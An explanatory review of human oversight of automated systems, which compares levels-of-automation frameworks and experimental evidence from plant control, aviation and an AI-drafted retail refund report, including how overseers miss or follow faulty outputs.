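# Levels of automation and human oversight of automated decisions: evidence from engineering and its transfer to service work

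## What does it mean to oversee an automated decision?

Automation is the use of a machine to perform a function that a person formerly carried out. The US Federal Aviation Administration used a similar definition in its 2003 human factors design standard. The definition covers an autopilot, a controller that keeps a tank at the right pressure and a program that drafts letters to customers. Such machines differ in how much of a function they perform and at which step, from gathering information to carrying out an action, but few of them work without people. The engineer Thomas Sheridan writes in *Automation* that some combination of people and machines does better than either alone, and that the person in that combination usually acts as supervisor.

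Engineers use the term supervisory control when a person stops doing a task and watches over a machine that does it. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop of nine specialists, compared it to an office where a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then summarise the results for the manager. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. In the strict sense of the term, the computer also closes a control loop, meaning it measures the state of a process through sensors, acts on the process and measures again, with only a blanket authorisation from the person. In a looser sense, the term also covers a computer that only turns raw data into a display, or a brief command into detailed actions.

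The supervisor works in a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the result. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reverses the closing doors. The division of work is more intricate in a nuclear power station, where electronic safeguards start automatically when conditions become extreme, and operators must then take the follow-up actions. Operators manage less threatening failures themselves from the beginning.

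The supervisor cannot be aware of everything in so complex a system and sees the process only through the computer. How closely people check therefore depends on how trustworthy the system seems to them, which, as the workshop's members pointed out, need not match how trustworthy it is. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an article on process industries with examples from the flight deck, describes another difficulty. Designers may automate a plant's running and shutdown but expect the operator to take over just when the process has stopped behaving normally.

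### A plant operator and a retail employee

An operator in a process plant has the classic supervisory job. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recreated it with engineering students and a simulated life-support plant for a spacecraft. Five subsystems automatically kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other values within target ranges. Occasionally a valve leaked or jammed, or a sensor failed. A fault-diagnosis aid then raised an alarm, displayed a diagnosis and proposed a sequence of actions. The student carried out the actions by hand and sent a repair order. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid could be wrong. To check its diagnosis, a student could click on tank levels, flow rates and a graph of the past four minutes, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The student also had to attend to two small side tasks.

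A retail employee who handles refunds does a different kind of oversight. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) asked people recruited online to play a customer service representative at an electronics shop. Participants read the details of a refund request in which the customer had reported a missing charger. They then saw a refund report that did not mention the charger, which the scenario attributed to generative AI (software that composes text), and accepted or rejected it before it went to the finance department. The employee in this job must judge whether a fluent report is faithful to the facts of the request, and has no alarm to respond to, no process that drifts out of range, and nothing to take over by hand.

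### Four steps, and how people fail at each

Oversight is a person's task of noticing, diagnosing and correcting errors in what an automated system decides or does. The FAA divides fault management into four steps: detection (noticing that something is wrong), diagnosis (finding out what it is), prognosis (judging what will happen otherwise, in order to decide what to do) and compensation (carrying out the correction). A seminar of psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists led to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), whose framework has nearly the same steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Assessing the risk is broader than diagnosis, which suits AI systems whose workings are opaque. A retail employee, for example, needs to find the charger that the software left out, but can leave it to others to work out why.

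A person must complete every step to correct an error, so someone who does well at each step can still leave many errors uncorrected. If a person succeeds nine times in ten at each of the four steps, given success at the one before, they correct 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent, of the errors, and about a third get through.

Overseers fail to notice a problem when the relevant evidence is hidden, late or scattered across several systems, or when it is within reach but they don't look. Monitoring is tiring, and people do it badly over long periods. The FAA advises against purely monitoring tasks of more than 20 minutes at a stretch because laboratory studies have found that performance declines within that time. The refund case is difficult for a different reason: a report that omits the charger reads as smoothly as one that includes it, so the employee must remember to check the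 customer's request without a prompt.

A person can look at the evidence and still miss the fault. Late in the plant experiment, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and most of the students ordered the repair it suggested. About a fifth of these students (three or four people, as the study was small) had opened every reading they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong. They may have misread the numbers, or read them correctly and deferred to the aid anyway. The experimenters worked from a log of mouse clicks, which shows which readings a student opened but little about how the student interpreted them.

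An overseer who has correctly diagnosed a problem must still decide what to do about it. The plant operator who has found a leak must judge how soon the pressure will matter. The employee who has spotted the missing charger can send the report back, ring the customer, or let it pass because they think finance will not care. Gaube and colleagues say that the expected downsides of intervening and of being wrong affect this judgement, as does unclear responsibility. In their analysis of a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would be divided in a way that left neither person feeling obliged to act.

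Making the correction requires authority, skill and time. The plant operator has to steer the faulty subsystem by hand until the repair takes effect, and such skills fade when a machine normally does the work. The FAA therefore requires that people remain able to recover from an emergency without relying on skills that automation has eroded. It also warns of problems when an automated system confines users to options that do not fit the situation. A retail employee whose screen offers only "accept" and "reject" has this problem, because neither button adds the charger to the report. At worst, an organisation makes overseers responsible without giving them any real power to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control.

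An override is any replacement of an automated output with another decision. An override does not prove that oversight succeeded, because the output that the person replaced may have been right.

### Omission and commission errors

Researchers distinguish two errors that people make when they rely on automation. An omission error occurs when someone fails to act on a problem because the automation did not flag it. A commission error occurs when someone follows an automated output that is wrong.

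Bahner and colleagues provoked both omission and commission errors in one session, in which 14 faults occurred over 100 minutes. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth. At the tenth fault, 80 percent of the students who had only been told that failures were possible made an omission error by letting the plant reach an extremely critical state before they reacted, if they reacted at all. The figure was 18 percent among students who had met two missed alarms during training. At the fourteenth fault, 74 percent of all the students made a commission error by sending the wrong repair order, and the training made no difference. The percentages are rough because the analysis included only 23 students, but the contrast suggests that a person can be on guard against missed alarms and still follow a false diagnosis.

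The distinction between commission and omission errors fits alarms and advice well, but written summaries less neatly. An employee who accepts the refund report makes a commission error by following an incorrect output. The same employee fails to act on the missing charger because the report does not mention it, which fits the definition of an omission error. One lapse can fit both definitions because a summary serves as advice and also filters what its reader sees. "Commission error" is the better label for the refund case because the employee receives a defective report and approves it.

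### Before, during or after

Organisations also differ in when they involve a person. The person may approve each output before it takes effect, as the retail employee does, or monitor a machine that acts on its own, with the power to stop it, as the lift operator does. The person may also review outputs afterwards, as a senior radiologist does when auditing diagnoses that colleagues made with the help of AI.

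Approval, monitoring and later review differ in what happens if the overseer does nothing. Under approval, the work waits, and a queue builds up behind anyone who reads carefully, which tempts them to accept. Under monitoring, the machine carries on. Until an error occurs, an observer cannot tell an attentive monitor from an inattentive one, and even an attentive monitor is limited by the time between the first sign of trouble and the damage. Later review cannot prevent the error in the case being reviewed, but it allows more time and can reveal patterns that no single case shows.

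Gaube and colleagues emphasize that last advantage. Approval and live monitoring both fall under what they call real-time oversight, in which a person halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm. They distinguish this from a systemic layer, in which developers watch performance over many cases and recalibrate or retrain the system, and a compliance layer, in which officers enforce regulations and contracts. If a system treats two groups of people unequally, for instance, the pattern may only be detectable across a few thousand decisions, so even a conscientious overseer who approves outputs one at a time will not find it.

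Many jobs combine these arrangements. The plant operator monitors the subsystems until the aid raises an alarm, then approves or rejects its diagnosis. This is why the students could make both an omission error and a commission error with the same aid within about half an hour.

### From control rooms to service work

Most of the classic evidence comes from work like a plant operator's. Sheridan and Hennessy listed the applications of supervisory control as vehicles, continuous processes such as oil, chemicals and power generation, and robots and other machines in manufacturing, in space and under the sea. Bainbridge wrote about process plants and cockpits. In *Fault management in supervisory control*, which reports experiments on a maritime control task, the operator's main duty is to monitor whether the system stays within ranges specified in advance. A supervisor with such ranges knows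 beforehand what would count as an error.

Much current use of AI resembles the retail employee's. In a post about their research, Le and Kunz point to customer service agents who write emails with generative AI, marketing teams who create content with it and analysts who use it to summarise reports. Much of this is service work, done for and with a particular customer whose input shapes what counts as a good outcome. Human oversight is also a legal matter, since Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act provides for people to oversee high-risk AI systems, a category that includes both industrial and office systems.

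Researchers already apply the same ideas to engineering and service work. Gaube and colleagues applied a single template to air traffic control, automated insulin delivery, medical diagnosis and hiring, and found it useful in all four. But its usefulness does not show that people in these kinds of work notice and correct errors equally well. The missing charger is an easy case because the customer reported it and anyone can check. If the report had instead described the complaint in a colder tone than it deserved, or recommended a partial refund where a generous shop would give a full one, two experienced colleagues might disagree about whether there was an error.

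An error is well defined when someone can show it against an agreed standard, with evidence that the overseer can get in time. Only some errors in refund work meet this test, so knowing that a task is service work is not enough to tell whether its errors are well defined. It is still unclear whether fifty years of findings about people like the plant operator apply to people like the retail employee, and to which of the errors that reach the employee.

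## How do the classic frameworks divide work between people and machines?

The plant operator and the retail employee both approve or reject a machine's proposal, but the two machines do different parts of the job before that decision. Since 1951, engineers and psychologists have devised schemes to describe such divisions of work. The first compared the abilities of people and machines in general, and later ones graded how much a machine does at each step of a task.

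### The Fitts list

In 1951 a committee under the psychologist Paul Fitts published a report on air navigation and traffic control, with short lists of what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. The committee judged people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, generalising from examples and exercising judgement. It judged machines better at responding quickly, applying force precisely, repeating routine tasks, computing, holding information briefly and doing many things at once. A designer could use the lists to assign each function to whichever performed it better.

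Engineers later nicknamed the Fitts list approach MABA-MABA, for "Men Are Better At, Machines Are Better At", as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts. Some entries on the list are out of date, since computers now store far more information than people do, and for longer. A designer also needs data on how well people and machines perform the particular task under the new system's conditions. Fitts and his colleagues recognised this and saw the need for a research programme to collect the data. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning quote a researcher who concluded in 1985 that such data did not exist and probably never would, and more than 65 years after the list appeared, they think he was right.

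The Fitts list also assigns each function entirely to either a person or a machine, so it does not cover cases where an employee approves a refund that a computer has calculated.

### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Many underwater jobs differed each time, so engineers could not automate them completely and needed arrangements between manual and automatic control. With one arm that MIT engineers were developing at the time, an operator could record the movements for taking a nut off a bolt, replay them by pressing a button and take back control by pulling on a stick.

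Sheridan and Verplank's report contained a ten-level scale. The table paraphrases the shortened version that later became standard and applies each level to an invented refund system.

| Level | Division of work | In a refund system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without help | The employee reads the request and settles it alone |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options | The screen shows every remedy the shop offers |
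| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few | The screen shows a replacement, a part refund and a full refund |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option | The screen recommends a part refund |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves | The software pays once the employee clicks "approve" |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes it within a set time | The software pays after ten minutes unless the employee stops it |
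| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person | The software pays and notifies the employee |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request | The software pays, and the employee can look up the payment |
| 9 | The computer acts and itself determines whether to inform the person | The software pays and reports only the cases it classes as unusual |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the person | The software pays and no employee is involved |

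The largest practical change comes between levels 5 and 6, where the person stops approving actions in advance and instead monitors them and can veto them. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ in what the person finds out after the computer has acted. The scale therefore combines the person's authority over an action with their information about it, although the two can change separately. For example, a shop could let its software pay refunds without approval and still show the employee every detail of every payment.

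Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions of the levels more seriously than anyone expected.

Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy, from *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), also has ten levels but derives them differently. It divides a task into four functions (monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it) and assigns each to the person, the computer or both. This gives 81 possible combinations (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), and Endsley and Kaber named ten of them. At the "decision support" level, for example, the person and the computer both generate options, the person selects one and the computer implements it. At the "rigid system" level, only the computer generates options, and the person must choose among them. The refund screen with only "accept" and "reject" is close to a rigid system.

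Designers had usually assigned each task to either a person or a machine. Endsley and Kaber were interested in intermediate levels of automation because these might keep operators involved in the work, and so better able to follow its state and take over when necessary.

### Four stages, with a level at each

Sheridan and Verplank's scale mainly concerns decisions and actions. It does not distinguish a computer that only sorts the evidence from one that leaves the evidence alone, provided the person decides in both cases. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, filled this gap by dividing automation into four stages:

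1. Information acquisition is the gathering and filtering of data.
2. Information analysis combines the data into an assessment, such as a diagnosis or a forecast.
3. Decision and action selection is the choice of what to do.
4. Action implementation is the execution of that choice.

Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system's profile consists of four levels. The fault-diagnosis aid in the simulated life-support plant was highly automated at the first two stages, since it raised the alarm and diagnosed the fault unaided. At the third stage it recommended a repair, which is level 4 on the older scale. The students carried out the actions by hand, so the fourth stage was mostly manual. The levels are largely independent, so a doctor can, for example, choose a treatment without help after a fully automatic diagnosis.

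Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to guide design as well as describe it. The designer first chooses which stages to automate and sets a provisional level for each. The designer then judges the design by four primary criteria, which concern its effects on the people who will work with it: mental workload, situation awareness (whether they know the current state of the system or case, what it means and what is likely to follow), complacency and loss of skills. If the effects are unacceptable, the designer changes the levels and judges the design again. Once the effects are acceptable, the design must also meet secondary criteria, chiefly the reliability of the automation and the consequences of wrong decisions and actions. *Designing automation for human use* (published online in 2010) adds ease of integration with other systems.

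Suppose a shop wants software to choose refunds and pay them when an employee clicks "approve" (level 5). This reduces employees' workload, but those who only click may stop reading requests, lose track of customers' complaints and, after a year, be worse at settling difficult cases themselves. The designer might therefore choose level 3, where the software offers a few remedies and the employee picks one. The secondary criteria could also justify different levels for different refunds. Level 5 may be enough for a cheap cable, because a mistake costs little and the shop can correct it the next day, but a mistake over a charger that caught fire could be more serious and harder to correct.

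The procedure sets the order of the questions, but the designer decides how to weigh the answers. It gives no rule for deciding, for example, how much loss of situation awareness to accept in order to save ten minutes of work. Two careful designers could apply the model to the same shop and choose different levels, although Parasuraman and colleagues described it as an objective basis for choosing what to automate. *Designing automation for human use* presents quantitative models as a complement to the procedure and leaves integrating the two approaches to future research.

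### Degree of automation

With four levels for every system, it is no longer obvious what "more automated" means. Researchers who compare systems therefore use the degree of automation, an ordinal measure, which ranks systems without specifying how far apart they are. It rests on three postulates, all of which assume that other factors are equal:

- A higher level is more automation than a lower one.
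- A later stage is more automation than an earlier one.
- As a consequence, a combination of higher levels and more automated stages is also more automation.

These postulates can be illustrated with two stages, analysis and decision, each scored 0 if it is manual, 1 if it has a low level of automation and 2 if it has a high one. A system that scores 2 for analysis and 0 for decision, written (2, 0), is more automated than one with (1, 0), because its level of analysis is higher. A system with (0, 2) is more automated than one with (2, 0), because the same level occurs at a later stage. A system with (2, 2) is more automated than one with (1, 0), because its automation reaches both a higher level and a later stage.

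The postulates don't determine whether (2, 0) or (0, 1) is more automated. The first could be refund software that reads the request and writes a full assessment of the complaint, then leaves the remedy entirely to the employee. The second could be software that ignores the complaint and only lists the remedies that the shop allows for that product. The first has the higher level, and the second has the later stage. Comparing their total scores requires a weight for each stage, and nobody has established such weights. With equal weights, the totals are 2 and 1, which makes the first system more automated. If a step at the decision stage counts three times as much as a step at the analysis stage, the totals are 2 and 3, and the order reverses.

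Some systems can't be ranked by their overall level of automation. This matters for AI tools that write text, because they often do a lot of analysis but leave the formal decision to a person. An organisation that replaces a simple recommendation tool with software that writes long case summaries may have increased automation, reduced it, or made a change that can't be ranked as either.

### The refund report, stage by stage

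The refund task in Le and Kunz's study fits the four stages fairly well at first.

| Stage | What the software does | What the employee keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Selects details from the customer's request | Access to the original request |
| Information analysis | Turns the details into an account of the complaint | A chance to compare the account with the request |
| Decision and action selection | Offers a finished report | The choice to accept or reject it |
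| Action implementation | Supplies the text that goes to the finance department | Control over whether it goes |

The classification helps locate the error. The software left out the charger at the first stage, when it selected details from the complaint, but the employee has to catch the omission at the third. To do that, the employee needs to see the original complaint. A better explanation of the analysis would not help much, since the analysis may be sound for a complaint that doesn't mention a charger.

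The table also shows that a level applies to a particular decision. Releasing the report is at about level 5, since nothing goes to finance without approval. Whether to pay the customer is a separate decision, which the report may influence heavily without formally determining it.

The scheme is harder to apply when the software writes directly to the customer. Consider the reply "We are sorry that a small accessory was missing and have added £5 to your account." It contains a fact, a judgement that the problem is minor and a compensation amount, and sending it makes a promise to the customer. When a language model produces all of this in one draft, the designer cannot set different levels of automation for analysis and decision, and the employee cannot step in between them. The word "small" is part of the analysis but also makes £5 look reasonable, so an employee may not question the amount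 without first noticing that word.

A designer can separate the stages again by making the software work in steps. It could list the facts with the customer's own words beside them, wait for the employee to choose a remedy, and only then draft the reply. This adds clicks and gives up some of the time the software was supposed to save. Even then, a reply with the right facts and the right sum can be bad because its tone is cold, and that fault doesn't clearly belong to any of the four stages.

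### Describing, predicting and prescribing

People use these schemes to describe which functions a machine performs, to predict how people will behave (for example, that they will notice fewer faults at a higher level of automation), and to recommend a level to designers. A scheme that works for one of these purposes may not work for another. Recommendations depend on predictions, because a designer has no reason to prefer level 3 to level 5 without some expectation of how people will behave at each.

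A single ladder of levels can fail even to describe how people use automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report by a working group on flight-deck automation, which found that several airlines had started with policies that defined levels as a simple hierarchy. In operation, the airlines found that pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, in many combinations that do not line up from less to more automation. They revised the policies to let pilots choose the appropriate combination. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker described the schemes of Sheridan and Verplank and of Endsley and Kaber, then asked whether anybody in the room found the concept useful, and nobody did.

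These cases are most problematic for frameworks that rate a whole system on a single scale. The four-stage model describes a cockpit better because it allows a separate level for each function. But Jamieson and Skraaning argue that each added dimension makes the description more faithful to one system and less useful for generalizing about many.

Defenders and critics of level schemes disagree mainly about the schemes' predictive value. David Kaber, who co-wrote the 1999 taxonomy, reviewed the evidence in a 2018 position paper. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he conceded that results from individual experiments conflict, but wanted to keep the schemes because they are useful and human factors researchers have nothing better to offer designers. He proposed finer-grained models and more data from realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts poorly is not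 useful, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. They suspect that the concepts are at fault, in which case refining them will not help. They also deny that a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, mostly in laboratories, supports predictions for complex workplaces.

Researchers need some way to state what they varied in an experiment, and levels of automation can serve that purpose even if they turn out to predict little. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves refer to "four levels of procedure automation" in one of their experiments with nuclear plant operators. The objection to keeping a poor predictor just because there is no better one is sound, but it applies to using the levels for prediction, not for description.

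Kaber also argued that the idea of levels is useful, pointing to the six levels of driving automation that the engineering society SAE adopted and car makers use. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the SAE scale is a negotiated simplification, because it leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance even though both intervene in driving. A standard can give manufacturers and regulators a valuable shared vocabulary and still be a poor guide to how drivers will behave.

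### Objections to dividing the work at all

A more basic objection is that work can't be divided into independent parts. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that the schemes assume substitution, meaning that a machine can take over a function while the rest of the job stays the same. They argue that automation instead transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. For example, an employee whose software now writes the refund reports has to proofread them instead of writing them, a task that nobody allocated.

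This is a strong objection to the Fitts list. It is weaker against Parasuraman and colleagues, who say in their summary that automation changes human activity rather than just replacing it, and can create new demands for coordination. Their primary criteria are meant to assess those changes before the system goes into use. The remaining disagreement is about whether designers can foresee what to assess, since a designer can measure the workload of proofreading only after realising that proofreading will be the person's job.

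Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines get along together. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich took a similar approach, which they called interdependence. They argue that a designer should work out what each party needs to see, anticipate and influence in the other's work. For the refund report, this might mean showing which sentences of the request the software used, so that the unused sentence about the charger stands out. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, another critic of levels, rejects the idea of machines as partners and wants designs that make human responsibility clear. Jamieson and Skraaning welcome teamwork as one factor among several but warn that focusing on it alone would also narrow design.

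Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to a scale with human control at one end and automation at the other, because it implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He treats human control and automation as separate dimensions. An airbag has high automation and low human control, since it must inflate before anyone could decide. Playing the piano involves high human control and low automation, and a mousetrap is low on both. He wants most complex systems to be high on both, and gives the example of surgical robots that let surgeons make more precise incisions in hard-to-reach places.

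He also describes the dangers of too much automation and too much human control. The designers of an automatic flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX believed it could not fail, left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes, so aircraft have interlocks that stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the plane is on the ground.

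The surgical robot shows that more automation can give a person finer control over a task. The four-stage model can also describe this case, since the surgeon decides where to cut and the machine helps at the implementation stage. Shneiderman believes that the model's goal is still full automation, but a designer who follows its procedure can choose a low level of automation for any stage. A single decision also still involves a trade-off between automation and human control, because software cannot both pay a refund without approval and leave the approval to the employee. Shneiderman's two dimensions are most useful as a reminder to ask what control a person has over the whole task, which a designer cannot tell from a level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

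### Levels for AI agents

Levels of automation have reappeared in proposals for AI agents, which are software that pursues a task through many steps with little instruction. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a framework for AI models that write software, defend it and attack it to find flaws. The framework has five levels of autonomy, three human roles and five criteria for choosing a level: the consequence of an action, its reversibility, the time available, how verifiable the result is and the exposure to adversaries. Parasuraman and colleagues had already included consequence among their secondary criteria. Adding verifiability allows two equally consequential actions to have different levels if one is easier to check.

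Ghanem reserves three functions for people rather than having them approve everything: authority over the specification that defines correct behaviour, accountability, and the power to halt the system as a last resort. He cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which human involvement was strictly banned. The competing AI systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced accepted repairs for 68 percent of those they found.

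His framework also covers something that a profile of levels leaves out, which is whether the party that does the work and the party that checks it tend to fail on the same cases. Let b be the probability that the builder makes an error in a given case, and t the probability that the checker misses it. Provided that the two fail independently within each case, the share of cases in which an error gets past both is

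average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for the builder are also hard for the checker. Suppose that half of all cases are easy, with b = 2 percent and t = 10 percent, and half are hard, with b = 18 percent and t = 70 percent. Errors then escape in 0.2 percent of easy cases and 12.6 percent of hard ones, or 6.4 percent overall. This is 1.6 times the 4 percent obtained by multiplying the average rates, 10 and 40 percent. Ghanem argues that AI models with shared training data or a common base model will tend to have overlapping blind spots, even if different companies supply them. Researchers have measured correlated failures between pairs of AI-generated programs, but he presents it as a hypothesis that builders, defenders and attackers all fail together.

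Ghanem points out that human checkers also stop missing errors independently of the machine if they read its verdict before forming their own view. A retail employee who reads the refund report before the customer's request, or never reads the request, is in this position, even though the level of automation is the same in either order.

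## Do people cope worse with failures when more is automated?

A designer choosing between two degrees of automation needs to know how much worse the results will be under each when the machine fails. Many researchers expect more automation to give better results while the machine works and worse ones when it doesn't. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In 1983, Bainbridge gave reasons to expect it, years before researchers had run many experiments comparing degrees of automation.

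### Why taking over is hard

Operators usually take over an automated process because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal running requires. They must be able to steady the process by hand and know enough to work out what is wrong. Bainbridge cites studies in which operators moved a process to a new setting. It settled quickly after a few adjustments by experienced operators, but swung back and forth around the target when inexperienced operators controlled it. Without practice, operators lose above all their sense of how strongly to act and when. Someone who has only monitored a plant for years may therefore control it like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

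Automation also weakens operators' knowledge of the process. People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this. Many who monitored automated plants in the early 1980s relied on skills they had gained by running them by hand, and there was concern that their successors would lack those skills. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who must suddenly take over from a machine doesn't have that time.

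Plants have alarms because people are poor at monitoring for long periods, but someone must then notice when the alarm system fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not guarantee that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, even if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the task.

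Bainbridge's argument covers both losing skills, which happens over long periods without practice, and losing track of the system's current state, which can happen within a single shift. Experiments with newly trained students can test whether people lose track, but they can hardly test the loss of skill, because the students have no long-practised skill to lose.

### A failed navigation aid and a wrong icing aid

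In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to a problem. They then made the system fail and measured how long people took to decide without it. Slower decisions were associated with poorer situation awareness. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system worked. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people take in a recommendation without working through the problem themselves. The experiment has since been used to argue for intermediate levels of automation.

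An aid can also fail by giving wrong information. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested this with pilots and a simulated system for dealing with ice on an aircraft. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, explain that ice changes how an aircraft performs and responds to the controls, but pilots have difficulty sensing these changes, and the thickness of the ice does not indicate them reliably. The flight recorder of an airliner that crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994 stored 96 measurements that helped investigators find the cause, but the crew did not have this information during the flight.

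Sarter and Schroeder divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, another had a status display, which showed the icing condition, and the third had a command display, which showed the pilot what to do. Of the four stages, the status display automated analysis and the command display automated decision selection. Each pilot flew 20 simulated landing approaches. The experimenters varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing condition was, when the icing began and whether the pilot used the autopilot.

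Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots using them did worse than pilots with no aid. The drop in performance was especially large with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a status display may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. Each group had only nine pilots, but the task came from their own field.

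The two experiments involve different problems. When a navigation aid stops working, the person knows they must now decide alone. A pilot whose command display is wrong gets no such signal and, in icing, has little other evidence to check the command against.

### Combining 18 experiments

Other experiments gave mixed results, and most were too small to settle the question. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their 2014 meta-analysis, which looked for an overall pattern across 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers worked with ranks.

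They ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at 0. They then ranked the same conditions by outcome, such as speed or accuracy, and gave two conditions different ranks only if the difference was statistically significant. For example, if an experiment compared three degrees of automation and people did significantly better only at the highest, the conditions would have ranks 1, 2 and 3 for automation, and 1.5, 1.5 and 3 for performance.

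Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. It takes every pair of conditions and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and those that they put in opposite orders (D). In the version that allows for ties,

tau = (C − D) / √((N − T₁) × (N − T₂)),

where N is the number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking. The example has three pairs, of which two agree and one has a tie in performance, so tau is 2 / √(3 × 2), or .82. A tau of 1 means that the rankings agree completely, and −1 means that one reverses the other.

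The researchers calculated tau for each experiment and averaged the results:

| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau | Positive / zero / negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +.51 | 12 / 3 / 1 |
| Performance on side tasks while it works | 8 | +.29 | 3 / 5 / 0 |
| Performance after return to manual control | 9 | −.34 | 2 / 2 / 5 |
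| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 2 / 4 / 5 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −.24 | 2 / 4 / 6 |

The evidence is strongest for the benefit in routine work. If automation made no difference, the probability of an average at least this far above zero would be about 1 in 2,000. The evidence is weaker for the drop in performance on return to manual control (p = .031) and for the loss of situation awareness (p = .049, just under the usual threshold of .05). These tests are one-tailed, which means they count only results in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would double the last two p-values to about .06 and .10.

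The evidence on workload is weaker than reported. The paper gives a p value of .056, but its test statistic of −1.284, from 12 experiments, corresponds to a one-tailed p value of about .11.

Tau also doesn't measure how much better or worse people did. An experiment that finds a significant difference between two conditions scores 1 or −1, whether the difference is a second or several minutes. An experiment too small to detect a real difference scores 0. Every experiment counts equally in the average, however many people took part.

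The lumberjack effect is not by itself a reason to automate less. A designer must weigh the benefit when the machine works against the loss when it fails, taking into account how often it fails. Suppose a modest degree of automation saves two minutes per task when it works but adds 98 minutes when it fails, while a higher degree saves three minutes but adds 297. If p is the probability of failure, the average savings are 2 − 100p and 3 − 300p minutes. The higher degree is better if fewer than one task in 200 fails, and the modest degree is better above that rate. The meta-analysis gives the direction of such differences but not their size in minutes, which designers need to make this comparison.

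### Is there a critical boundary?

The researchers also proposed that people cope much worse with failures once a machine goes beyond analysing a situation and selects what to do about it. In six experiments they picked out because these compared conditions on both sides of this boundary, tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return to manual control, much stronger than in the full set. They suggested that choosing an action helps people keep track of the situation, much as generating words helps people remember them.

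However, only two of the six experiments measured what happened after a breakdown. Their values for return to manual control are −.82 and −1, which average −.91. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch carried out both experiments, and two of the three researchers also worked on the meta-analysis. The figure for routine performance is also uncertain, since the six individual values average .74 rather than .68.

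The seven remaining experiments on return to manual control average only −.17. This fits the proposal, which predicts a large performance loss across the boundary and a small one elsewhere, but two experiments by one group cannot establish it. Sarter and Schroeder's experiment provides some separate support, because pilots' performance fell more with a wrong command than with a wrong status display. However, it tested how people perform with wrong information, so it is not direct evidence about taking over after a breakdown.

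Based on these results, the researchers recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever taking over poorly would be a serious concern. They also doubted the simpler advice that medium levels of automation are best, since each increase seemed to bring both a benefit and a drawback. But ranks cannot show whether the drawback grows steadily or stays constant up to some level of automation. If it stays constant at first, a designer could automate up to that level without making failures worse.

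### What the meta-analysis counted as failure

In the meta-analysis, "return to manual control" means that the automation broke down completely after working for some time, and the person had to do the task alone. The researchers classed following wrong advice, along with omission errors, as a sign of poor situation awareness rather than as this kind of failure, because a person who makes such an error has not realised that the automation is wrong. They combined these errors with direct tests, in which experimenters ask people about the state of the system.

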